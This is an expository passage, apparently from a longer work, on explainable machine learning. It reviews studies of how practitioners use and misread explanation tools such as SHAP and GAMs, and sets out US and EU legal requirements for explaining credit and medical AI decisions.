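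Other participants were less careful about the difference. A researcher who built a model to detect faulty oil pumps hoped it would show which factor had made a pump fail, so the company could prevent the next failure. But a vibration that helps the model predict a failure may be only a symptom of a worn bearing.

### What people mean by "explain to justify"

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked with language software, ten listed as industry staff and five as academics. They sorted each person's motives into categories from earlier research. By their table, 13 of the 15 wanted to "explain to justify", and nine of those gave no other kind of motive. Six wanted to control or improve a model, which included debugging.

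The category is too broad to be strong evidence that justification is the main aim. It covers trust and legal compliance as well as transparency and understanding why a model made a prediction, so it could easily include people who wanted to know the true cause of an output.

When asked what makes an explanation useful, people most valued faithfulness and simplicity, and one researcher wanted an explanation that "actually reflects what the model does". Many people whose stated goal was trust or acceptance therefore still wanted the explanation to be true of the model. If they are right to want both, respectable reasons written afterwards would not satisfy them.

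Eleven of the 15 participants (73%) said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The most common methods were SHAP and LIME. Even with a random sample of 15, this result would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 48% to 89%, and these participants were volunteers from among 94 people the researchers contacted. The figure also doesn't show why the methods fell short. Participants complained both that they had no agreed way to test an explanation and that the software was slow, badly maintained and hard to use with large models.

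Newer studies leave the same uncertainty. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) asked 20 people, interviewed between April and November 2025, whether "explanations or justifications" were available for the systems they used. Someone who answered yes might have been thinking of SHAP scores or a validation report. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers and product owners at news organisations, cites earlier research in which engineers mainly used explanation tools to debug and develop models.

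Some practitioners avoid the problem of faithfulness by choosing a simpler model. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, 18 of whom used models that are interpretable by design. Nine of these 18 used no post hoc methods, so they did not have to check whether a separate explanation matched the model. Only about a fifth of the 43 worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of how common this choice is in companies.

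As AI models increasingly write explanations themselves, practitioners also have to judge AI-written explanations. *ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine people about how they do this, including five research scientists at large technology companies. Three had never had to evaluate explanations directly and drew on similar tasks, such as judging translations.

Hong, Habiba, Dhaini and their colleagues do not report asking anyone to choose between a causal explanation and a record of good results. People's interview answers may also differ from what they do when using a tool.

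### How data scientists misread the tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use interpretability tools on a model with problems that the researchers had planted. The model predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which has the form

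score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each f is a curve for one input, so a user can plot exactly how age, for example, affects the score.

The researchers asked about six problems and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
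| Some high earners' ages had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs recorded the same facts about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six on average. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

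The problem with age shows how a faithful explanation can mislead. The researchers changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38. Suppose 250 people in the data are actually 38, and 75 of them (30%) are high earners. If another 240 high earners are now listed as 38, the share of high earners listed at that age rises to 315 out of 490, or 64%. A model trained on this data will learn to give a higher score at 38, and a chart of the model will correctly show a spike there.

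One participant did not know the reason for the spike but said it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" The test could not have exposed the error, because it used the same faulty ages. In both cases, the tool correctly reported what affected the model's output, but the participant took this as a fact about people's incomes.

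Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular or their charts looked transparent. Two lost trust in them, one after failing to understand how SHAP calculated its scores.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but had no detectable effect on how ready they thought it was for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated its readiness above the midpoint of the scale.

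Some people made up reasons why the false charts made sense. One thought it natural that the model would predict a high income for a married white graduate in a full-time private job. More experienced data scientists were harder to mislead. People using GAMs read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP, and were quicker to doubt the model when the charts were false.

Both models were about 90% accurate on test data, and some participants gave good performance figures as their reason to deploy, so it would be unfair to conclude that most data scientists will deploy a model because of a nonsensical explanation. This correlational justification could be sensible if the test data were sound, but if they contained the same false ages, the accuracy figure would not reveal the problem either.

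More experience with machine learning may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports a study of 18 practitioners at a large technology company, followed by trials of early designs for learning aids with seven. It found that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching about interpretability methods as they worked.

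### Satisfaction, trust and accuracy

An explanation can please people, persuade them or help them decide well, and these effects need not go together. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses with advice from a model that is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20:

| Explanation | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Advice followed | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
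| None | 70 | 14 | 84 | 76 |
| Persuasive | 78 | 19 | 97 | 79 |
| Informative | 74 | 8 | 82 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation increases trust the most. It also increases accuracy slightly, because the model is usually right, but the doctor accepts 19 of its 20 mistakes instead of 14. The informative explanation gives the best results and makes the doctor follow the model slightly less often. Researchers who measured only trust would choose the wrong explanation, and those who measured only accuracy would not see that the persuasive explanation made the doctor worse at catching errors.

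Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, make a similar complaint about medical AI. They argue that trust has to be justified, so it is a mistake to measure it by how satisfied users are or how plausible they find an explanation. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is especially dangerous in medicine because it can give doctors misplaced confidence.

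In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown measured several of these effects. Their system writes short texts about the evidence for a prediction. They used it with a classifier that predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall over ten working days. Thirty-three people with no special knowledge of investment answered 1,948 questions about 487 companies. For each company, they saw the prediction alone or with a chart, the text, or both, and said whether they would buy or avoid the stock.

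| | Prediction only | Chart | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Agreed with the prediction | 85.2% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Said the information helped | 45.8% | 78.4% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

When people saw both the chart and the text, their decisions improved by about 8 percentage points, while the share who felt helped rose by almost 39 points. They also agreed with the classifier slightly less often, which Biran and McKeown take as a sign that the justifications helped people spot its mistakes.

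The accuracy figures are strangely low for a choice between two options. We can find out why from two other figures in the paper. Let r be the share of rising stocks that people bought, p the share of their purchases that rose, and s the share of all the stocks that rose. Then

accuracy = 1 − s · [1 − r + r(1 − p)/p].

For people who saw only the prediction, r was 0.155 and p was 0.566. The equation becomes 0.239 = 1 − 0.964s, so s, the share of stocks that rose, is about 0.79. Anyone who bought every stock would have been right about 79% of the time.

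The same figures imply that people bought about 22% of the stocks when they saw only the prediction, and about 31% when they saw both the chart and the text. In a rising market, buying more stocks improves accuracy even if people choose them at random. Buying the extra 9% at random from the stocks they had avoided would have added about 6.5 of the 8.3 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that justifications change decisions and please people, but weaker evidence that they help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

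Biran and McKeown describe an earlier study of film recommendations, from 2000, in which Herlocker and colleagues found that users were most satisfied with simple justifications, such as how people with similar tastes had rated the film or the presence of a favourite actor. Some more technical justifications, including the system's confidence, did worse than no justification. These results concern satisfaction, and a film that people with similar tastes enjoyed could still be a poor choice for the user.

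### How much trust do explanations add?

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22). They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the text. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who find a system more explainable than average will also trust it more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

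The correlation also varies widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results is due to something other than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation could be close to zero in some settings and almost 0.4 in others.

People can trust a tool for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated the carbon footprint of their travel. The residents appreciated a detailed account of the calculation, but it did little to change their view of the tool. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers, rather than a for-profit company, had made it.

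A correlation of 0.20 combines cases in which people rightly came to trust a good model with cases in which they wrongly came to trust a bad one, so it does not show whether explanations help people trust the right systems. An explanation revealing that a diagnosis was based on a hospital tag should reduce trust, but that reduction would count as a failure in a study that treated trust as success.

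### When explanations help people accept wrong advice

Hong and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues in which users of clinical decision software tended to rely too much on its recommendations and too little on their own expertise. Good explanations don't always prevent this. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the output of a model with few inputs, but this did not affect how willing they were to follow it. Too much transparency could even make them follow the model when it was wrong, because they had too much information to take in.

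This result suggests that people can over-rely on a model even when its explanation is faithful. Showing all the workings of a simple model faithfully explains its output, but a person who is busy following the arithmetic can still miss an absurd input.

Other experiments had the opposite result. In one, Senoner and colleagues gave radiologists maps that made them better at overruling the system when it was wrong. A radiologist can check the system's advice independently by comparing a highlighted patch of lung with what a lesion looks like. This may be why the maps helped, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that we can't be sure.

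Reading the case before seeing the model's recommendation may also matter, because a doctor who has already reached a diagnosis at least notices when the model disagrees. The physician with the mortality model said that, in the projects he knew of in his organisation, a person always reads the case first.

### Clinicians who could change the model's reasons

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used concept bottleneck models to let people test the reasons for a model's predictions. Given a photograph of skin, the model first estimates the probability that each of 22 features, such as scale or plaque, is present. It then uses only those estimates to predict whether the condition is malignant. Users could change any estimate with a slider and see whether the prediction changed.

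Moving a slider is an intervention, so users could find out which features affected the second stage, but moving sliders could not show them why the first stage predicted that scale was present.

Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, including trainees, each diagnosed ten images. Seven used the sliders, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's prediction. A change that does not alter the prediction can also be informative, because it suggests that the diagnosis does not depend on that feature alone.

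Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The researchers divided them into eight groups, four using a model that was about 99% accurate and four using one that was about 81% accurate. For each model, one group saw only the advice, a second also saw the concepts (such as the total of the player's cards), a third saw the concepts and had sliders, and a fourth had the concepts, sliders and saliency maps. Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them.

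Furby and colleagues found that the explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Showing the concepts without sliders had a similar effect on accuracy. Using the sliders often increased trust, and this trust was sometimes misplaced.

Agreement is a poor goal if the model is often wrong. The skin model was right about only seven of the ten images. A doctor who always agreed with it would have scored 70%, so anyone who could get eight right alone would have done worse by following it.

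The experiment does not show that causal explanations are useless for decisions. Each blackjack group had about 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. All 12 doctors had sliders, so there was no comparison group without them. Furby and colleagues found that people had to interact with the model several times before they understood how it reached its decisions, and ten images may not have been enough.

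A study of image labelling reported a similar result. People who could choose which part of the picture the model looked at were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people who saw a fixed prediction. They often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

### The comparison that these experiments leave out

None of these experiments compares the decisions of people given a faithful account of what caused an output with those of people given only a correlational justification for the same output. Furby and colleagues come closest to providing the causal account, because users could verify the model's reasons, but their other groups saw less of the same kind of information rather than a record of similar cases. Biran and McKeown's texts combine the two aims, since they compare each input's actual effect on the output with its typical effect. Kaur and colleagues compared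 true charts with false ones, and measured whether people would deploy a model, not how well they judged individual cases.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested several tools on the same task in their experiment with dog-breed classifiers. The tool most like a list of similar cases was a list of influential training images. But calling an image influential is a causal claim about the model's training, so the list is not a purely correlational justification.

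A direct comparison would be easy to design. A bank could ask 300 loan officers to review the same refusals, some of them mistaken. One third of the officers would see which changes to the file would reverse the decision, another third would see how 50 similar borrowers had repaid, and the rest would see only the score. The researchers would count how often each group upheld correct and mistaken refusals, and measure satisfaction separately.

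The result would probably depend on the kind of mistake the model made. The officers who saw that a single missed payment had lowered the score by 70 points should be more likely to question a refusal caused by a mistyped weight. If the model had weighed every input sensibly but was wrong about an unusual group of borrowers, the officers who saw that 48 of the 50 had repaid should do better. The test would therefore need both kinds of mistake, in proportions close to those at a real bank.

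## What the law asks for: causes, reasons or test results

Lawmakers and regulators have set requirements without waiting for a direct comparison of causal explanations with correlational justifications. A bank in the United States has to tell a refused applicant which factors led to the refusal, and a company in the European Union that scores people automatically has to explain how it used their data. Bank supervisors and the officials who review medical devices mostly want test results. A bank may therefore need to give an applicant a causal explanation of a scoring model's decision and give its supervisor a record of the same model's performance.

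### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. America's Credit Unions, in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, quotes the part of the regulation that says it is not enough to tell applicants that the refusal followed the lender's internal standards or that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The bank would therefore break the rule if it told our applicant only that 560 is below 600.

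The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

This requires the lender to give causes, whether or not they are good reasons. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender can't cite the 17 defaults among 50 similar borrowers in the notice if the model never used them, however well they support the refusal.

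When a lender combines a score with a human review, the CFPB similarly requires the notice to give the reasons from the stage that produced the refusal. Suppose our applicant fails the score, so the file never reaches a loan officer, who would have refused the loan anyway because of the applicant's unstable job. The notice must give the factors that lowered the score. If the applicant passes the score and the officer then refuses the loan, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the score used some of the same facts.

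The explanation can still be very thin. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, and the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. In the case of the mistyped weight, the bank could comply by citing the missed payment, without mentioning the typing error.

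### A scorecard with two correct answers

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 88, and an applicant gets 20 points for income, 30 for credit history and 10 for job tenure. The total is 60, so the lender refuses the application. To choose the principal reasons, it may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants.

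| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Job tenure | 10 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 30 | 87 | 27 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income when compared with people who only just passed, but on credit history when compared with all applicants. The CFPB accepts either comparison, and any other method that gives substantially similar results to one of them. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore both comply while listing different reasons first for the same refusal.

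Comparing an applicant with other applicants shows how the scorecard arrived at its total. This is not correlational justification, because the comparison doesn't use data on who repaid. When a model only adds up points, the applicant's shortfalls from the average of all applicants are the interventional SHAP scores without their minus signs. Here the SHAP scores are −10, −15 and −2, which add up to −27, the difference between the applicant's total of 60 and the average of 87. Comparing the applicant with people near the pass mark is the same calculation with a different baseline.

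Both lists are correct. One gives the reasons the applicant scored lower than a typical applicant, and the other gives the reasons they scored lower than someone who barely qualified for the loan. The second comparison is probably closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

Neither list shows what the applicant would have needed for approval. If the applicant matched the people near the pass mark on income, the total would rise to 75. Matching them on credit history as well would bring it to 85, and the application would still be refused. A counterfactual explanation would show which changes would be enough, but Regulation B doesn't require one.

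More complicated models don't assign separate points to each factor, so lenders need an attribution method to find the reasons. The choice between the two versions of SHAP has legal consequences, because the conditional version can attribute part of a score to an input that the model ignores, such as the warning letter that follows a missed payment. A notice that cited the letter would name something the model never scored, which the commentary doesn't allow. The CFPB doesn't mention SHAP there, but its wording fits the interventional version better.

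### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB once gave lenders more direct advice about complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) said that lenders could not tick the nearest entry on the CFPB's own sample checklist, such as "insufficient number of credit references provided", if it did not reflect the real reason.

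The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the regulation and the official commentary remain. Neither makes an exception for complex models, so a lender still can't excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by saying that nobody understands its model.

The CFPB made a larger change in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* explains that the agency removed the "effects test" from the regulation and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which can arise when a lender applies the same policy to everyone but harms one group more than others. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The rule also changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes, but not the duty to give reasons.

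Removing the effects test makes causes more important in discrimination claims under Regulation B. A gap in refusal rates is no longer enough by itself, so applicants need evidence that a lender treated someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Tom's place in the kidney queue showed how hard it can be to establish this from outcomes. A short list of reasons may not help much either, since a lender could truthfully cite a factor that stands in for race.

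### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When it allows such a decision, Article 22 generally lets the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

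In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment worked. An Austrian court decided that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her.

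The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce her credit profile. The explanation must be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", according to a passage that datenschutz-notizen quotes. The company can't meet this standard by sending her a formula or a detailed account of every step. The original digitalis program that Swartout worked on would have failed it for the same reason.

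The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling our applicant that the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payment. The Court left national courts to decide whether an explanation is adequate. It did not say which changes a company has to report, so a company could still choose one that is true but unhelpful.

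The words "actually applied" matter most for the choice between causal explanation and justification. They exclude reasons that sound acceptable but played no part in the assessment. But they don't require an account of the model's mechanism, because a company can find out what made the difference to the result by rerunning the model with changed data.

The Court held that a company can't refuse to give an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure, so an official may see details that the applicant does not. That could help, because applicants can't rerun the model themselves to check whether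 the explanation is true.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers some decisions made by people. Someone can ask the organisation that uses an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

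A bank could describe the main elements of a refusal in a well-written justification, but it would also have to say what the system did. If its loan officers always follow the score's recommendation, the bank can't truthfully describe the score as one consideration among many.

It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and had a start date of 2 August 2026. But the European Commission's proposal for the amendment also delayed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until that article applies. An applicant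 could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The dispute makes little difference to fully automated refusals, because the GDPR already covers them.

### What bank supervisors want to see

Model validators at American banks worked for 15 years from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 jointly with two other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

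The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) separates conceptual soundness from outcomes analysis. To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines how developers designed, built and tested the model, what they assumed and which data they chose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened.

Outcomes analysis can miss a fault that causes refusals. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 400, including 100 reliable people refused only because of the mistyped weight. The bank will learn how many of the 600 repay, but not whether those 100 would have. Defaults among the 600 could match the model's predictions perfectly while the bank kept refusing reliable people because of the error. A validator who read the weights, or reran some refused applications without the flag, would be much more likely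 to find it.

The guidance doesn't require such a check. It states that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. Benchmarking could expose the typing error if a second model approved the 100 applicants, but two models trained on the same faulty data may agree because of the same error. The guidance appears to permit a validator to rely on benchmarking and outcomes analysis, which provide only a correlational justification.

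SR 26-2 is also not binding. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, but the agencies consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and data and to keep checking its accuracy.

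The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would not cover a language model that reads loan files and recommends refusals. The OCC (2026) published a framework in November to help its examiners assess such systems. It calls them "super intelligence", the current administration's term for all AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework does not change banks' legal obligations or set new requirements. The framework does warn that a system's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

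NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticizes the guidance for failing to address the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already gives refused applicants a right to reasons, so the audits would probably add more than the guarantee, because an applicant who receives a list of four factors has no practical way to tell whether the model used them.

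### What medical-device reviewers want to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software that counts as a device. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence required depends on the type of device. For software that helps doctors find and assess lesions in medical images, the main requirements are in section 892.2090 of the federal device regulations.

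The maker must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. It must also report how accurately the software works by itself, using measures such as the share of real lesions it finds. The test set must include enough cases from important patient groups, and enough images taken under different conditions, to measure performance in each. Such testing could expose some shortcuts, such as reliance on a hospital tag, if the maker includes images from several hospitals.

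Besides good results on old images, the maker must show that doctors perform better with the software than without it. A program might find 90 of 100 lesions and still be useless if doctors already find the same 90. Comparing doctors with and without the software is an intervention, so the FDA asks for causal evidence of the software's effect on doctors. The regulation does not require an explanation of what caused each output.

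Explanations matter more when a developer wants its software to avoid device review. A 2016 law exempts some programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the program. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A clinician can check a drug recommendation against the patient's records and published guidelines, so good medical reasons may satisfy the review condition even if they don't describe the program's calculation. Those reasons would be less useful if the program had relied on something else, because the clinician wouldn't be reviewing the actual basis for the recommendation.

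### What practitioners must be able to produce

| Rule | What to produce | Is a justification enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal factors that led to the refusal | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | A clear account of how the system used the person's data, possibly showing how changed data would change the result | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Probably not |
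| SR 26-2 (not binding) | Evidence that the design is sound and that outputs match outcomes | Usually |
| FDA rule for lesion-finding software | A description of the algorithm, its accuracy, and evidence that it helps doctors | Yes, if it includes the comparison of doctors with and without the software |
| US exemption for clinical decision support | A basis for each recommendation that a professional can review | Probably |

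The rules that protect the person affected by a decision require disclosure of its actual causes, while the rules for approving a model mostly accept evidence that it works. None of these rules requires an explanation of the model's full mechanism. The notices and explanations also don't have to show that a decision was fair, so a lender can comply with Regulation B and still owe the applicant the kind of reasons Babic and colleagues have in mind.

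Record-keeping may matter as much to a bank as the choice of explanation tool. A bank that retrains its model every month and keeps only the latest version can't reproduce a refusal from last spring. To do that, it would need to save the applicant's file and the version of the model that scored it.
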